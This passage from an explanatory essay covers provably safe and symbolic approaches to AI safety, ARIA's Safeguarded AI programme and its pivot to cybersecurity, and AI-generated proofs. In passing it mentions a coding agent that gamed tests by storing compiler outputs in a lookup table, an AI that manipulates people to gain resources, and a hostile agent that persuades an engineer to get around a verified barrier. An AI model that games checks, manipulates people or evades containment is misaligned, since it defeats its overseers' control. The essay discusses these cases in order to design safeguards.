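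The specification raises similar problems. Forbidding a chatbot to give harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. For example, it is hard to define when a car's camera software has correctly recognised a cyclist, but easier to define a collision. They also expect AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them differ. They also consider letting a neural network define a concept within the specification. This makes more specifications possible, but it brings back the problem with the warehouse robot's *person_ahead* function, because the proof would depend on a definition that nobody can read.

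### The cost of forcing a model into symbols

In 2025 Thane Ruthenis proposed building a symbolic world model, separate from any agent that would act on it. People would audit the model by reading it, so its concepts have to match concepts that people have or can learn. Ruthenis hopes to achieve this with information theory and research on "natural abstractions", the idea that different minds studying the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts.

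A critic objected that this would require a revolution in program synthesis, or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis replied that a problem that looks impossible in one field can be manageable in another. Before the car, for example, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour might have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding. The critic was not persuaded, because researchers in program synthesis have tried hierarchical representations for decades and have long combined them with neural networks. Research on natural abstractions might suggest that a readable world model is possible, but the critic saw no sign that it had produced a practical way to build one. Ruthenis offered to explain the plan's advantages privately, since publishing them might not be a good idea.

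The difficulty can be described as a setting on a dial. Suppose a search for a model minimises

error + λ × number of parts,

where λ determines how strongly the search favours small models. Imagine that the best model with a million parts is wrong 2% of the time, and the best with 1,000 parts is wrong 20% of the time. If λ is below about 0.00000018, the search chooses the large model, which nobody can read. If λ is higher, it chooses the small model, which makes ten times as many mistakes. A real search has many options in between, but at each of them it may have to give up accuracy to become more readable.

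One participant in an online discussion argued that pushing a neural network slightly towards symbolic form or sparsity (using few connections) leaves it almost as messy as before, while pushing it hard removes the flexibility that makes deep learning work. The participant estimated that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, and thought that searching for symbolic programs would be even less efficient. By that estimate for sparsity, training that now takes a week would take about 2 to 19 years on the same hardware.

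A researcher who had worked on one of the sparse methods thought these figures were too pessimistic because the team had tried only to make the method work, not to make it efficient. The researcher doubted it would ever match the leading methods, but argued that a readable model far behind the best could still teach people a lot about how intelligence works.

The trade-off varies by task. Google's seven-line scheduling rule, for example, beat deep reinforcement learning. The participant who described the trade-off also thought researchers could avoid it by discovering concepts that fit the world and building them into the search, which can make the model both smaller and more accurate. The designer of a language for reformatting names does this on a small scale by adding an operation for initials. Ruthenis's plan depends on finding such concepts for the world as a whole.

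### Too large to read, even in symbols

A world model built from good concepts might still be enormous, so its organisation would matter a great deal. If every part had a clear name and contained ten smaller parts, a reader could find any one of a million parts by reading about 60 names, ten at each of six levels. That would be enough to look up the model's assumptions about kidneys, but not to find out whether any plan it recommends could hurt somebody, because the answer might depend on parts scattered across the model.

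In a discussion of another project to understand intelligence well enough to write it as ordinary code, a critic pointed out that current AI systems already combine readable and unreadable parts. People wrote and understand the algorithms that train and run a language model, but they can't read the billions of numbers that training produces. A new learning algorithm written in readable code could easily leave people just as unable to read what it learned.

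The critic thought a realistic comparison was between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one written as 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. The Python would be only slightly less obscure. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about eight years to read it.

The project's defender replied that, compared with weights, it is easier to prove statements about code and easier for a tool to rewrite it in a more understandable form without changing what it does. The defender added that someone who understands the learning algorithm might be able to restrict what it learns, so that an AI designing solar cells never acquires concepts about human psychology. The critic doubted this, because an algorithm that can discover cars by watching a street will also discover people, and influencing people is a useful way to get resources for solar cell research.

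They also disagreed about limiting how many steps ahead an AI can plan. Such a limit is easy to set in a program that searches through possible plans, and the defender thought its effects would be easier to understand than those of giving a neural network less computing power. The critic replied that nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans first appear, and that a dangerous plan may need fewer steps than the intended one.

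These arguments may explain why symbolic approaches have few supporters in AI safety. In a discussion titled *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, one participant wrote that no known combination of neural networks and symbolic programs is meaningfully safer than deep learning, but considered it a big mistake that so few safety researchers work on the question. Another asked who would adopt a safer design, given the money and competition behind the current one. A new company would have to reach AGI before the leading laboratories or persuade them to switch.

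### From a gatekeeper for AI to cybersecurity

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. Its supporters hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

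The programme has since changed course twice. In late 2025 it cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities the team would have worked on were likely to appear anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof.

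The programme then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from an AI that people can run without it. The programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

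As of December 2026, the programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the call for proposals offered each team between £2.5 million and £3.5 million to build verified products, which another team would attack using AI. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that the teams work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their goals. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so it's too early to judge the results.

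### Cheap proofs and partial guarantees

When Tegmark and Omohundro published their plan in 2023, they thought the hardest parts were generating the code and proving that it met the specification, and they hoped AI would soon be able to do both. AI agents have since rebuilt the verified part of CompCert and proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, so this hope now looks much more realistic.

The AI doesn't have to be reliable for this to work. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes Cobblestone, a system in which a language model suggests proofs that may be wrong. Cobblestone identifies the valid parts, keeps them, and tries again on the rest, so the finished proof is sound. Dalrymple also sees proofs as a better training signal than tests, because they are much harder to cheat. The coding agent that stored compiler outputs in a lookup table would have had little success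 if it had been required to prove its code correct, provided that the specification was right.

That condition now matters more. Ammann writes that as proof becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit carefully. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The experiments at Lincoln Laboratory suggest that reviewers need a lot of help with this. Ammann also acknowledges that the amount AI can contribute still depends on its reliability and alignment.

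It isn't yet clear how well AI can write proofs about real software. Galois, a verification company, argues that current tests of AI-written proofs rely too heavily on toy examples and leave out complications such as programs that do several things at once. It is developing a more realistic benchmark with funding from ARIA.

Supporters of proof think people should start before anybody can specify "don't harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro suggest beginning with properties that are easy to state, such as a rule that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Guarantees like this cover only part of a system but can still be useful. In HACMS, an earlier American research programme, attackers tried to break into real machines with verified components, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood the attacks.

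A partial guarantee is most useful when the verified part limits the damage that the rest can do. If a verified barrier blocks an AI agent's connection to a power station's controls, the agent can't operate them through that connection, even if it is opaque or hostile. It could still persuade an engineer to operate them, which a proof about the barrier doesn't rule out.

Dalrymple has become less hopeful about guarantees for advanced AI. Mint's *'We will be outcompeted'* quotes him as saying that, given the economic pressure, the science needed to make such systems reliable is unlikely to arrive in time. He calls controlling and mitigating the downsides "the next best thing". Proving the security of software that millions of people already use fits that aim and doesn't require writing down a model of the world.
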